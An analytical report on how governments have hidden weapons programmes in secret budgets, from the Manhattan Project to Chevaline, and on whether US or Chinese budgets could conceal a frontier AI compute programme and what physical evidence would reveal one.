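President Roosevelt approved full-scale work on an atomic bomb on 28 December 1942, after receiving a report that itemised about $500 million of costs. The work, known as the Manhattan Project, eventually cost more than $2 billion (Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*), or $30 billion to $50 billion in today's money, depending on the conversion (Veterans Breakfast Club's *The Manhattan Project*). The Nuclear Secrecy Blog's breakdown of costs by site runs to the end of 1945, so the $2 billion includes a few months of spending after the project became public.

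At first, officials paid for the Manhattan Project with money Congress had approved for other purposes. In Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*, Catie Edmondson, a *New York Times* reporter who investigated the funding, explains that they drew on large budgets such as the Army Corps of Engineers'. By 1944 they feared that Germany might be ahead and that diverted money was no longer enough, so they went to the leaders of Congress. Congress then approved $800 million, about 40% of the project's eventual cost, under the title "expediting production". Edmondson read the floor debates in both chambers and found no questions about it.

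Only seven or eight legislators knew that the money was for an atomic bomb. The secretary of war, Henry Stimson, asked them to hide the sum and discourage discussion of it. One senator got a call an hour before his briefing, with instructions not to tell even his staff where he was going. Sam Rayburn, the Speaker of the House, later told a historian that he had caught one of the briefed congressmen talking to a reporter. Rayburn told the reporter that a good American would not write about it, and the story never appeared.

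More members of Congress knew that the Army had a large secret project of some kind. In February 1945 the under secretary of war, Robert Patterson, told Stimson that he and General George Marshall, the Army's chief of staff, had mentioned the project in general terms to the House subcommittee on military appropriations, in closed sessions (Patterson (1945), in *Memorandum for the Secretary of War*). They were explaining why the requests for the Corps of Engineers and "Expediting Production" were so large.

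An outsider might therefore have noticed that these two budget lines were unusually big. But the residual method would not have revealed the hidden money, because it was inside printed lines. Both lines also paid for ordinary war work, so even a suspicious reader could not have told how much went to something else.

By the time of Patterson's memo, about 120,000 people worked at the project's sites, and members of Congress were hearing from constituents about waste and expensive housing. The War Department had refused to let Senator Harry Truman's committee on war spending visit the plant at Pasco, in Washington state. It had also put off Albert Engel, a Republican on the military appropriations subcommittee, who wanted to inspect the project. Engel now said he would demand an investigation unless he learned more.

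Patterson proposed showing Engel a rough breakdown of what the project had spent on land, roads, housing and industrial plant, which he thought would satisfy Engel for the time being. Patterson needed an answer within days, because the House was about to debate a report on War Department funds. The "Expediting Production" account was running short, and he had just asked another House subcommittee for permission to move other Army money into it. He had told its members that the project had cost $1.2 billion so far and had declined to answer several of their questions, but they did not object.

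Engel eventually visited the plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, with a few colleagues. The Army's refusals had convinced him that something unusual was going on there, according to Edmondson. The wider secret lasted until the United States bombed Hiroshima on 6 August 1945, just over 31 months after Roosevelt's approval. Within a week, the government published a technical history of the project.

It isn't clear that officials could have held off Congress for much longer. The project was nearly finished when Engel made his threat, and the war gave officials an argument for silence that they would not have had in peacetime. The government also censored the press.

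### Secret from Congress but not from Moscow

Soviet intelligence knew far more about the bomb than most members of Congress did. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist in the British team, and Ted Hall, a young American physicist, separately gave the Soviets the design of the plutonium bomb. Having two copies helped persuade Soviet officials that the design was not a trick, and they used it for their first nuclear test, in August 1949. Altogether, spies in the project handed over about 10,000 pages of technical material.

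According to the National Constitution Center's *On this day, FDR approves funding the Manhattan Project*, Stimson had persuaded Truman to drop his inquiry. Truman learned what the money was for only after he became president in April 1945.

In Britain, Winston Churchill likewise refused to tell even the ministers in charge of the armed services about the atomic bomb, according to *The Nuclear Certificate*, the British Academy's introduction to declassified Cabinet papers. In early 1945 the King's private secretary knew more about the bomb than anyone in the War Cabinet except Churchill and the minister responsible for it. Clement Attlee, who became prime minister that July, recalled that he had not known the bomb was nearly ready.

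Hiding money in a budget only works against people who rely on the budget for information. Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall worked on the atomic bomb, so they could pass details of its design to the Soviet Union without seeing the Army's accounts. A secret budget can therefore keep a project completely hidden from a legislature even when the rival state it is meant to deceive already has the weapon's design.

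### The hidden cost of Britain's first bomb

Attlee and five other ministers decided on 8 January 1947 that Britain would develop its own atomic weapon. Their committee met only once. The British Academy's *Chronology* notes that the committee did not include Hugh Dalton, the Chancellor of the Exchequer, or Stafford Cripps, the President of the Board of Trade. Three months earlier, both had argued that the country could not afford £30 million to £40 million for a plant to enrich uranium. According to the UK Government's *What's the context* (2022), the decision went against American wishes and committed "huge government resources that Britain could not afford".

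Britain kept the existence of its atomic weapons programme secret for 16 months. On 12 May 1948 the defence minister, A. V. Alexander, disclosed it to the House of Commons, but said that giving more detail would not be in the public interest. The cost stayed hidden for longer. When Churchill returned to office in October 1951, he was amazed to find that Attlee's government had concealed a budget of about £100 million from Parliament. Officials briefed him that December on how it had done so.

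In March 1952, a minister confirmed that the money was in the Ministry of Supply's Vote, the British term for a department's appropriation (Hansard (1952), the official record of Parliament). When a Labour MP complained about the concealment that October, the Conservative Sir Herbert Williams replied that the ministry's estimates for the current year contained precisely £100 million and that any member could easily have found it (Hansard (1952)).

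Williams's point is weaker than it sounds. He was citing estimates for 1952, when the government had already announced that it would test a bomb. His £100 million was also for a single year, while the disputed sum had built up over several years. And a figure in the estimates is much easier to recognise once you know what it is for.

MPs in the late 1940s had little information for estimating atomic spending. In November 1945 Attlee had told the Commons that the new atomic research station at Harwell would cost about £1 million to set up and £500,000 a year to run (Hansard (1945)). An MP who relied on those figures would have expected about £4 million of spending over six years, 4% of the amount that surprised Churchill. Attlee also said that other developments would probably need substantial sums, so he had not lied, but MPs could not have estimated the total from his answer.

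Moscow was probably better informed here too. Fuchs had come back from America to work at Harwell before Alexander said anything to the Commons, and he went on meeting his Soviet contact until early 1949.

The disclosure of the £100 million did not lead governments to publish such spending regularly. Churchill had fiercely attacked Labour for hiding it, but when the Labour MP asked him in October 1952 for more public control over such spending, he said he was content to follow the previous government's precedent. In 1956 the Minister of Supply, Reginald Maudling, refused to say what Britain had spent on nuclear weapons since 1951, saying he did not think any government had made a practice of revealing it (Hansard (1956)).

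Britain's atomic estimates for 1954–55 came to £53.7 million, but they covered mostly civil work and left out the armed forces' much larger secret spending, according to Papers Past's *Atom Research in Britain* (1954). By 1960 the government was publishing the Atomic Energy Authority's estimates after deducting certain receipts, which it kept secret (Hansard, 1960). If the authority had spent £90 million and received £40 million from undisclosed customers, for example, the estimates would have shown £50 million. Readers could not have worked out the full spending, because the document would have omitted both that figure and the receipts.

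### Chevaline

Chevaline was an upgrade to the Polaris missiles on Britain's submarines, meant to get their warheads past the missile defences around Moscow. Ministers commissioned studies of possible improvements in December 1967, and a small group of ministers approved development in October 1973. The Defence Secretary, Francis Pym, revealed the name to the Commons on 24 January 1980 and put the cost at about £1,000 million (Hansard, 1980). Until then, four governments had kept the project secret even from many of their own Cabinet members, according to *Britain and the Chevaline Project* (Stoddart and Baylis, 2003).

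The cost rose sharply while few people were monitoring it. In July 1974 a paper for a Cabinet committee put it at about £170 million over ten years. The government had already spent £50 million by then. That November the prime minister, Harold Wilson, told the full Cabinet that the planned improvements were "relatively cheap". By 1977 the estimate was £810 million, and Wilson's successor, James Callaghan, decided with a few colleagues to continue.

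Inflation explains only part of the increase. The British Academy chronology gives the 1977 estimate as £494 million in 1972 prices. Even if the £50 million already spent is added to the 1974 estimate, the real cost had more than doubled in three years. The Cabinet had agreed to something much cheaper, and the ministers who knew the new figure were already committed to the project. Secrecy may not have caused the increase, since projects that aren't secret also overrun, but it excluded people who might have objected.

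Pym told the Commons that deterrence was "primarily about what the other side thinks". By that reasoning, a missile upgrade that Moscow didn't know about could not deter it. Britain had good reason to hide how Chevaline's decoys worked, but it is harder to see why the project's existence and price had to be secret. Domestic politics may explain more. Labour had promised in its October 1974 manifesto not to move towards a new generation of nuclear weapons. Ministers could argue that Chevaline didn't break that promise, but they would have preferred not to do so in public.

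Part of the secret was already public before Pym's speech. In June 1979 he had mentioned a programme to modernise Polaris (Hansard (1979)), and in January 1980 he complained of mistaken public claims. An attentive outsider could have known that Britain was improving the missiles, but not what the work involved or what it cost. The US government knew more because Britain used American facilities for trials and tests.

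Pym said the programme had reached a stage where he could properly release more information. Development was nearly complete, so opponents could no longer save much by cancelling the programme. In the same speech he began to prepare MPs for a Polaris replacement that might cost £4,000 million to £5,000 million.

Two weeks later, an MP asked how much the government had spent on Chevaline in each of the previous three years, and Pym said he had nothing to add to an earlier reply (Hansard (1980)). Without yearly figures, outsiders could not go back through the old estimates and work out where the money had been. The total seems sound, or at least stable, since a later official estimate was about £1,030 million (Hansard). Running the whole Polaris force cost £165 million in 1980 (Hansard (1980)), so the upgrade cost about as much as six years of operating the missiles and submarines.

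The affair led the Ministry of Defence to begin giving the Public Accounts Committee, which examines government spending for the Commons, a confidential yearly statement on its major projects. But the ministry can leave a project out on grounds of national security. The Defence Secretary said in 1987 that Parliament's chief auditor "would expect to consult" the committee's chairman in such cases (Hansard (1987)). This resembles the American waiver for special access programs, except that even fewer legislators hear about the project.

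### The F-117 and the B-2

Harrison lists the F-117 attack aircraft and the B-2 bomber among the successful aircraft that the United States developed and even produced as secret programmes. Both use stealth technology, which makes an aircraft hard to detect by radar.

The F-117 first flew in June 1981, but the Pentagon did not acknowledge it until November 1988, more than seven years later. Until then, the Air Force flew it from a remote base in Nevada, mostly at night. The press was writing about a stealth fighter well before the announcement, and a crash in California in July 1986 added to the interest. By then the Air Force had built and flown a fleet of them.

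The government hid the B-2's design, and for years much of its cost, but not the project's existence. It announced in 1980 that it was working on stealth technology and soon confirmed that it wanted a stealth bomber. It did not show the aircraft to the public until November 1988.

Neither aircraft's final price would tell us how much a secret budget had held, because spending continued after 1988.

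### What gave the projects away

The shares of defence spending in the table are rough. Each is the project's total cost divided by about $300 billion of American spending on the Second World War, or by British defence budgets totalling very roughly £4 billion to £5 billion for 1947–51 and £40 billion for 1973–80.

| Project | Cost | Share of defence spending | Where the money was | Who knew | How long it stayed hidden | What ended the secret |
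|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | Over $2 billion | Under 1% | Corps of Engineers and "Expediting Production" | Seven or eight legislators; Soviet intelligence | 31 months from approval | Use of the bomb |
| British atomic bomb | About £100 million by 1951 | About 2% | Ministry of Supply Vote | Attlee and five ministers at the decision | Existence: 16 months; cost: about five years | Statement to Parliament; change of government |
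| Chevaline | About £1,000 million | 2% to 3% | Yearly amounts withheld | Small groups of ministers; the US government | Just over six years from approval | Statement to Parliament, after partial reports |
| F-117 | Unclear for the secret years | Unclear | Secret Air Force programme | Unclear | Over seven years from first flight | Official acknowledgement, after press reports and a crash |
| B-2 | Unclear for the secret years | Unclear | Secret Air Force programme | Unclear | Existence: soon public; appearance: until 1988 | Official announcement |

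Outside budget analysts do not seem to have been the first to discover any of these projects. Soviet intelligence learned of the Manhattan Project from people who worked on it. The public mostly learned of the projects when governments chose to disclose them, which was after using the weapon, when development was nearly finished, or when a new government had no reason to protect the old one. The National Reconnaissance Office is a partial exception, since a Senate report named it long before the Pentagon did.

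Weapons tests revealed less than one might expect. Britain announced its first atomic test more than seven months in advance. In May 1974 it carried out an underground nuclear test in Nevada connected with Chevaline, and Wilson's paper explaining it did not reach his Cabinet until September.

Engel and Truman are the best evidence that tracing spending can reveal a secret project. Both were looking for waste and found a project that officials would not explain. But unlike an outside analyst, they could ask to visit the sites and threaten an investigation, and Engel could question officials in closed session. Even so, Stimson persuaded Truman not to investigate, and Engel learned little until a few months before the end of the war.

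The table probably overstates the role of official announcements, because they have exact dates. A journalist's correct guess is harder to date, and a foreign intelligence service doesn't publish its successes. Soviet analysts may have worked out much about Chevaline or the F-117 long before the announcements without leaving any public trace.

People who work in Congress told Edmondson that legislators today would quickly leak a secret like the Manhattan Project to the press. She was less sure, because leaders would tell only a few senior members and, in her view, the people who reach the important committees tend to keep things to themselves. The history mostly supports her, since all the legislators briefed on the project kept the secret except one, who apparently talked to a reporter. The 120,000 workers and the local rumours caused officials more trouble.

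### The projects missing from the table

The table can include only secret projects that have become public, so we can't use it to estimate how often secrets come out.

Suppose a government ran ten secret projects, of which five became public after an average of six years and five never did. A historian would find only the first five and, with no evidence of the others, might wrongly conclude that all such projects come to light, after about six years on average.

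A project that began in 2016 and is still secret has already lasted longer than Chevaline, but nobody can add it to the list. Historians also rely on government files, which are released late. Britain declassifies little material on nuclear weapons for 30 years, according to the British Academy. Statecraft reports that about a third of the official history of the Manhattan Project is still classified, some 80 years after the bomb.

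The table probably over-represents successful and expensive projects. A weapon that enters service has to be shown to somebody eventually, and a government may want credit for it or need it to deter an enemy. But a project that failed on paper, or that officials cancelled before building anything, can remain secret.

These cases set a lower bound on how much governments can hide and for how long. The United States hid the $2 billion Manhattan Project from nearly all of Congress for two and a half years during wartime, and Britain hid most of a £1,000 million project for six years in peacetime. Other governments may have hidden more, or for longer. But it is hard to believe that a project as large as the Manhattan Project could go unnoticed in an open society, because by early 1945 its workforce and sites had made members of Congress suspicious, even though they could learn almost nothing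 from the accounts.

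## How much frontier AI spending a secret budget could hold

The Manhattan Project took less than 1% of American military spending during the Second World War, which helps explain how it fitted inside the Army's accounts. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given date and the work of building them. Much of its cost is in data centres full of specialised chips. The industry measures a data centre's size by the electric power it can draw, and a one-gigawatt data centre costs tens of billions of dollars. An analyst can compare that price with the money in a state's secret budget lines.

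### Two Pentagon requests, one of them secret

The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) explains how the Pentagon would spend the $350 billion it sought through reconciliation. It includes $46.0 billion for "Sovereign AI Infrastructure", which it describes in one paragraph. The Pentagon wanted to replace scattered clusters of AI chips with regional computing centres in the United States and abroad, a "strategic training core" and containerised computers for use in the field. Another $2.4 billion was for "AI-Enabled Deterrence", which would "accelerate disruptive capabilities". Further details were available only "at a higher classification".

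A table at the back of the overview gives the budget lines for both requests.

| Request | Title of the budget line | $ billion |
|---|---|---|
| Sovereign AI Infrastructure | Major Equipment, OSD (Office of the Secretary of Defense) | 29.5 |
| Sovereign AI Infrastructure | Defense Information Systems Agency (operations) | 12.3 |
| Sovereign AI Infrastructure | Sovereign Artificial Intelligence (AI) Infrastructure | 4.2 |
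| AI-Enabled Deterrence | Multi-Domain Joint Operations | 2.4 |

Only the $4.2 billion is in a line whose title mentions AI. It stood out because the line had no money in 2025 or 2026, and Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request to build U.S. Military's own AI infrastructure* called it one of the most striking entries in the budget. The $29.5 billion line is seven times as large, but its title is broad enough to include office furniture. DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal* describes a programme of exactly that size, called AI Arsenal, to build hardened data centres at several sites and fill them with chips. The data centres would be secure enough for the most sensitive intelligence work.

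The secret $2.4 billion is in a research line with an ordinary title. Anyone who counts only the lines labelled "Classified Programs", which make up the largest part of the $89.9 billion total for fiscal 2025, would miss it. Analysts usually have to guess that secret work is hidden under ordinary titles, but here the Pentagon's table shows it.

### What Congress did with them

Congress had not funded either request by early December 2026. Both depended on the reconciliation package, which divided Republicans from the start. In June the House Appropriations Committee approved a separate $1.1 trillion defence bill 34 to 27 and called the reconciliation plan "risky and uncoordinated", according to MeriTalk's *House Panel Advances $1.1T FY 2027 Defense Spending Bill*. House Republicans then drew up a smaller package with $60 billion for defence, and the House adopted the outline by a two-vote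 margin. The Senate did not vote on it before the November elections, as Mesa (2026) reports in *Trump pushes $350B military bill*.

Democrats won both chambers of Congress. Adam Smith, the incoming chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, said he wanted a defence policy that did not need more than $1 trillion a year (Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump’s $1.5 trillion defense budget to be blocked by democrats*). Republicans still had until January to pass the package alone, but their Senate leader, John Thune, said on 18 November that it was an "open question" whether they had the votes (CBS News' *Thune says it's still an "open question"*). Two weeks later, Defense Daily's *Trump Says $1.5 Trillion Defense Request ‘Cannot Be Cut’* reported that President Trump was insisting on the full request and that the package appeared to have reached a dead end.

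Senate appropriators want to move nearly $69 billion into the ordinary budget. Of that, $40.6 billion is for long-term missile contracts and $9.4 billion is for Golden Dome, according to Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' *Defense, 2027*. The remaining amount, about $19 billion, may include some of the $46.0 billion for AI infrastructure but cannot include all of it.

A secret budget could easily hold the $2.4 billion. Outsiders can follow the open request through Congress, but Congress could also approve the money in a classified annex, and the public might never know.

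### What a gigawatt costs

Epoch AI, a research institute that measures trends in AI, has estimated that a one-gigawatt site costs about $32 billion. Berg and Ho's 2025 essay for the institute, *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, contains enough detail to check that figure.

1. A server with eight H100s, an AI chip made by Nvidia, draws 10.2 kilowatts. Cooling and other overheads add a tenth, so one gigawatt runs about 713,000 chips.
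2. At mid-2025 prices, a dollar bought 22 billion operations per second. An H100 can do about 990 trillion, so each one cost about $45,000.
3. The chips for a gigawatt therefore cost about $32 billion.
4. Berg and Ho assume that hardware is about 80% of the total cost, which brings the total to $40 billion.

The price of a gigawatt of AI chips has probably risen since mid-2025. Berg and Ho expect chips to do 40% more work per watt each year and 30% more per dollar. A gigawatt of new chips therefore does 40% more work than a gigawatt of last year's, but each unit of work costs only 23% less, so the price per gigawatt rises about 8% a year. By the end of 2026, that would raise $32 billion to about $36 billion and $40 billion to about $45 billion. This is a projection from two trends, and a chip shortage or a new design could easily move the price further.

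| Price of one gigawatt | What $2.4 billion buys | What $29.5 billion buys | One gigawatt built over two years, as a yearly share of $89.9 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $32 billion | 75 megawatts | 0.92 gigawatts | 18% |
| $36 billion | 67 megawatts | 0.82 gigawatts | 20% |
| $45 billion | 53 megawatts | 0.66 gigawatts | 25% |

These capacities are upper limits, because a hardened building with intelligence-grade security costs more than a commercial one. The $2.4 billion may also be for a weapon, or software for one, rather than for data centres. The Pentagon put it in the part of the research budget that pays for components and prototypes, whereas most of the money for AI Arsenal is in procurement.

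If the Pentagon did spend all of it on computers, then by Berg and Ho's method, $2.4 billion of hardware running for 100 days could do about 14 times the computing that OpenAI used to train GPT-4, its leading model of 2023. That is about three-quarters of their estimate for Grok 3, the largest training run they knew of in mid-2025. But if the largest runs have kept growing fourfold each year, the trend Epoch AI had been studying, the same amount of computing would be only about a tenth of a frontier run by the end of 2026.

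### Whether the rise would show

A gigawatt built over two years would add $16 billion to $22 billion a year to secret spending, an increase that would be hard to miss. Even $16 billion would raise the 2026 total for the national intelligence agencies by 20%, at least twice any yearly change since fiscal 2006. Outsiders also notice much smaller changes in the classified lines. Forecast International, a company that studies the arms market, pointed out a $4.2 billion classified cut in the Air Force's funding in *Analyzing the Final FY26 Defense Appropriations Bill* (2026).

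Outsiders can see an increase without knowing what it is for, though. The $16.4 billion rise in the 2027 request for military intelligence is about one year's payment on a $32 billion site. Satellites are a much better explanation, but outsiders can tell only because so much of the new classified money is in the Space Force's lines. If the Pentagon had spread the same increase over several agencies' accounts, outsiders would have known little more than that something large had begun.

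Officials who wanted to avoid a visible increase would have several options, each with a cost.

Officials could take the money from other secret programmes, leaving the total unchanged. At $16 billion a year, they would have to cut the rest of the classified lines by nearly a fifth, and the people whose satellites or aircraft were cut would have reason to complain to the committees.

Spreading construction of a $32 billion site over five years would lower the annual cost to $6.4 billion, or 7% of the classified lines. But a dollar would buy nearly three times as much computing in the fifth year as in the first, so part of the site would be out of date before it was finished. Slow building was less of a problem for a reconnaissance satellite, which had no commercial rivals that improved every year.

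Unspent balances wouldn't go far. Even the National Reconnaissance Office's $3.7 billion would pay for only about 115 megawatts at the lower price.

The most practical way to hide the spending is in ordinary budget lines. The $29.5 billion in "Major Equipment, OSD" shows that one vaguely titled line can hold most of the cost of a one-gigawatt AI data center. The amount would still appear in the published budget, and somebody would ask what the equipment was. Dividing the money among ten such lines would hide it better, although total procurement spending would still rise.

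Analysts would probably not read much into a 5% change in the classified lines, so a secret American programme could add about $4.5 billion each year, enough for 100 to 140 megawatts, without drawing attention. The 5% is a rough judgement based on how often these totals change for routine reasons, and an analyst with many years of data on the same lines might notice a smaller change.

An outsider watching the budget could at least see the increase for a large site a year or more before its computers were running, because the Pentagon can be slow to commit money. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* criticizes the Pentagon for having committed only half of the 2025 reconciliation money almost a year after the law passed.

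### A project on the Manhattan Project's scale

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AI that could match people across most kinds of work. Berg and Ho estimated how large such a project might be, assuming that the government would start it, pool private companies' computers and spend about the same share of national output as the Manhattan Project or the Apollo moon programme did in its peak year.

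Spending on the Manhattan Project reached 0.4% of American output, which Berg and Ho put at about $122 billion a year today. NASA's spending in the Apollo era reached 0.8%, or $244 billion. Spending the larger amount for three years would buy enough computing for a training run about 300 times as large as Grok 3's. Berg and Ho reached a somewhat higher figure by projecting Nvidia's sales to American companies and assuming that one project controlled nearly all the chips. They settled on a figure between the two, 500 times, for a run by the end of 2027.

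Even the smaller budget, $122 billion a year, would not fit inside the secret one. It is 36% more than all the classified lines in the fiscal 2025 request, and more than the $109.0 billion that Congress appropriated for national and military intelligence combined in 2026. The Manhattan Project is a misleading comparison here because it took 0.4% of output when the war was consuming a huge part of the economy. The Senate Appropriations Committee puts its 2027 defence budget at 3.22% of output, so a project that took 0.4% now would use about an eighth of that budget.

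Berg and Ho's estimate of the electricity needed, 7.4 gigawatts, is probably too low. Their project has computing power equal to 27 million H100s, which would draw about 38 gigawatts at the server wattage they give. If chips did 40% more work per watt each year, it would take almost five years to bring that down to 7.4 gigawatts, and the project lasts about three. They also assume that the chips do useful work at 40% of their rated speed, and they seem to have reduced the power in the same proportion. Without that reduction, the estimate would be about 18 gigawatts. This fits their budget better, because $244 billion a year for three years would pay for roughly 18 gigawatts at $40 billion per gigawatt.

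They acknowledge other weaknesses. A war over Taiwan, where the chips come from, might both prompt such a project and cut off its supply. Engineers need to run smaller experiments before a huge training run, and money can't shorten all of them. A government buying this many chips would also raise their price. These problems make a project on that scale harder to carry out, especially in secret.

### Using computers that somebody else bought

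All these comparisons assume that the state pays for the computers. It might not have to, because a government could bring private companies' computers under one organisation for much less than the computers cost. Berg and Ho's second calculation starts with $99 billion of hardware already in the United States and adds purchases averaging $230 billion a year, in line with what private companies were expected to buy anyway. They think that combining this computing would alone advance the growth of training runs by about a year.

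Renting computing capacity instead of buying it changes the estimate most. If the owner of a one-gigawatt, $32 billion site writes off its cost over four years, as Berg and Ho do with hardware, the site costs $8 billion a year. A 100-day training run would then cost about $2.2 billion, or about $3.1 billion at a $45 billion site, before electricity and the owner's profit. The $2.4 billion for AI-Enabled Deterrence, which would buy at most 75 megawatts, could therefore rent a gigawatt for roughly 80 to 110 days. At mid-2025 performance, that is enough for a run about 12 times the size of Grok 3's. A run that size would be at the frontier in late 2026 if the fourfold growth has continued.

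A secret budget too small for a frontier data centre could still hold a frontier training run on rented computers. The rent would be less than 3% of the classified lines, well within the changes that analysts ignore. It might not appear in an estimate of secret procurement and research at all, because agencies often pay for services from operating accounts. Lackey (2026), in *The Pentagon’s AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem*, says that the Pentagon buys most AI software for its commands this way. His company sells such software and he was arguing for more funding for it, but he has no obvious reason to misstate which account pays.

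The Pentagon already plans to use some computers it doesn't own. The overview of the $46.0 billion lists "specific contractor owned contractor operated capabilities" alongside the government's own centres, but doesn't give their share.

Lending makes the state's part look smaller still. When the US government makes a loan, the budget records the loss it expects, which is much smaller than the amount it lends. The Pentagon requested $20.0 billion to cover expected losses at its Office of Strategic Capital, which can lend up to $200 billion under the 2025 reconciliation law. At that ratio, a $32 billion loan for a one-gigawatt site would appear as $3.2 billion of spending. The office's purpose includes "critical technologies", which could cover data centres, although the overview doesn't mention any. Lending is better for making an AI programme look cheap than for hiding it completely, because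 the borrower has its own accounts and lenders.

A small item in the same request could become harder to track. The Pentagon asked for $1.0 billion to start a National Security Investment Fund, which may invest in AI hardware among many other things. After that, the fund would be financed by its profits and the sale of government assets, with no further appropriations, so it would not appear in later budget requests however much it invested.

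The state can also provide things other than money, such as land. The Pentagon is leasing land on military bases to private companies that want to build data centres, according to Raw Story's *'It's just not right': Lawmakers sound the alarm on sneaky Pentagon move* (2026), which relies on reporting by Politico. The companies pay for the buildings and chips, so the lease adds little or nothing to government spending. Members of Congress from both parties may object for different reasons, but the House defence spending bill now requires scrutiny of proposed data centres on bases, according to *Appropriators weigh in on data centers, minerals loan* (Picon, 2026).

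Finally, the government could use the Defense Production Act to make companies fill its orders before anyone else's. Berg and Ho note that it used the law more than 100 times during the Covid pandemic, and they suggest using it to get power equipment sooner and even to requisition electricity from nearby plants. The government would normally still have to pay to use what it took, but not for construction, which the companies would already have paid for.

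This objection limits what a budget estimate can prove. Low secret spending on AI is good evidence that a state hasn't secretly built its own frontier data centre, but poor evidence that it hasn't used one. Renting has limits, though. If a state takes a gigawatt of capacity for three months, other paying customers can't use it, and a commercial building may not meet the security standards that the Pentagon wants for its own sites. The owner's managers, engineers and investors would also have to keep quiet about a very large customer.

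### The cheaper task of matching last year's systems

A state may not need the best AI system. The Pentagon requested another $500 million for projects that would use AI in cyber operations, intelligence reports, manufacturing and maintenance. A model that was a year or two old might be good enough for much of that work. Building such a model costs far less than building a frontier model, and the difference grows each year.

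Suppose a frontier training run costs $1 billion today. With 30% more computing per dollar each year, the same run will cost $770 million in a year and about $590 million in two. Better training methods reduce the cost further, because they get the same results from less computing. The rate of this improvement is harder to measure than the price of chips. If better methods also halve the computing needed each year, matching the $1 billion model will cost $385 million after one year and about $150 million after two.

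By contrast, if the largest runs use four times as much computing each year and chips improve by 30%, the cost of a frontier run roughly triples annually. After two years, a frontier run would cost about $9.5 billion instead of $1 billion. Building at the frontier would then cost a state more than 60 times as much as matching the old system.

A secret budget could easily hide $150 million. One classified Army line, for components and prototypes, is larger than that. Even if experiments, staff and failed attempts tripled the cost to $450 million, that would be 0.5% of the Pentagon's classified lines, too little for anyone to find with the residual method.

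A state that follows others saves money by copying published methods and learning from others' mistakes. It can also avoid the expense of training by running a finished model. The Pentagon is already putting commercial models into planning and intelligence work, DefenseScoop reports. But a state that wants a capability nobody else has can't save money by following. An analyst therefore has to decide what the suspected programme is for before deciding whether a budget could hide it. Almost any secret budget could hold a programme to match the systems of two years ago, but probably none could hold one that owned enough computers to lead the field.

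### The same comparison for China

China publishes no total for secret programmes, so analysts have no equivalent of the $89.9 billion to divide by. They can only compare the cost of a site with broader figures, which are also disputed. The table uses $16 billion a year, the American cost of a one-gigawatt site at the lower price.

| Measure of Chinese spending | $ billion a year | One gigawatt built over two years, as a yearly share |
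|---|---|---|
| Official defence budget, 2024 | 232 | 7% |
| Fravel, Gilboy and Heginbotham's estimate of defence spending | 471 | 3% |
| High American estimates of defence spending | 700 | 2% |
| Bank of America's forecast of government capital spending on AI, 2025 | 56 | 29% |

The price is uncertain too. Construction is cheaper in China, but American export controls restrict its access to the best chips, so a Chinese site may need more chips and power for the same work. A site with the same computing power would take about 3% of the official defence budget each year if it cost half the American price, and 14% if it cost twice the American price.

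None of these shares would rule out a secret site. The two independent estimates of Chinese defence spending differ by $229 billion, enough to buy seven one-gigawatt sites a year at the American price, so outsiders wouldn't notice an additional $16 billion. The residual method wouldn't reveal it either, because that method subtracts from a published total, and none exists for the money outside China's defence budget.

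Even a project on the Manhattan Project's scale would be hard to rule out from budget evidence alone. China's annual output is roughly $19 trillion at market exchange rates, and 0.4% of that is about $75 billion. This is a third of the official defence budget but only 16% of the $471 billion estimate. If the Bank of America forecast is right, the Chinese government was already putting three-quarters of that amount into AI in 2025, spread over many agencies, funds and companies. It might then hide such a project mainly by directing this publicly known money to one purpose.

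China also has less need to spend through its budget, because it can use the data centres of its state-owned telecoms operators. The American figures are good enough that secretly building a gigawatt of data centre capacity would probably cause a visible increase in them. Outsiders can't rely on China's accounts to reveal such a project, and China is probably limited more by its supply of advanced chips than by money.

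## Evidence outside the budget that would reveal a hidden AI programme

A frontier AI programme needs electricity, buildings, chips and people, which outsiders may be able to see or count. To test a budget estimate, an analyst works out how much of each the money would buy and then looks for it.

Analysts could test Bank of America's forecast that China's government would put $56 billion into AI in 2025 by looking for new data centres. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, a data centre costs about $38 billion for each gigawatt its computers can draw. At that price, $56 billion would pay for about 1.5 gigawatts, almost nine times the present capacity of Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia. If analysts found only two new state-funded sites the size of Horinger, either the forecast was too high, most of the money went elsewhere, such as into chip factories, or many sites escaped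 notice.

Physical evidence can also reveal some of what budgets miss. A secret American programme could probably add 100 to 140 megawatts a year before the rise in classified spending drew attention. Outsiders have a fair chance of spotting a single site of that size from above, but Epoch AI warns that they may miss many sites below 100 megawatts.

### Electricity

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) estimates that 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draw about 130 megawatts. A site that large needs a substation nearby, and the grid operator has to plan for its demand. In 2024 the American grid operator MISO published announcements of new loads, many of them large data centres. Infrared images may show whether a site is working, because chips that run day and night keep a building at a nearly constant temperature.

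Electricity use is a much weaker clue for smaller data centres. A site with 5,000 H100s draws only about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes. Scher and Thiergart think this is too little to help find a secret data centre. They cite a 2023 estimate that about 500 data centres worldwide had more than 10 megawatts of capacity. More than 80% of the electricity that data centres use is for purposes other than AI, so heavy use gives an analyst a place to look but doesn't identify an AI programme. A state may also have generators that no grid operator records.

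Better chips make old capabilities easier to hide because they use less power for the same work. If the work chips do per watt keeps growing 1.6-fold a year, the trend Scher and Thiergart cite, chips three years newer could match 100,000 H100s on about 32 megawatts. But the power drawn by frontier training runs would grow about 2.5-fold a year if their computing grows fourfold a year and runs don't get longer.

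### Cooling equipment and permits

Chips turn the electricity they use into heat, and the equipment that removes the heat usually stands outdoors. Epoch AI uses that equipment to measure data centres in four steps.

1. Analysts identify the type of cooling unit in a sharp satellite image, count the units and their fans, and measure the fans.
2. A statistical model, based on the specifications of hundreds of products, gives the heat that one unit can remove.
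3. The analysts multiply by the number of units and divide by an allowance for heat from power supplies and lighting. The result is the power the computers can draw.
4. They convert the power into a number of chips, using evidence about which chips the owner has been buying.

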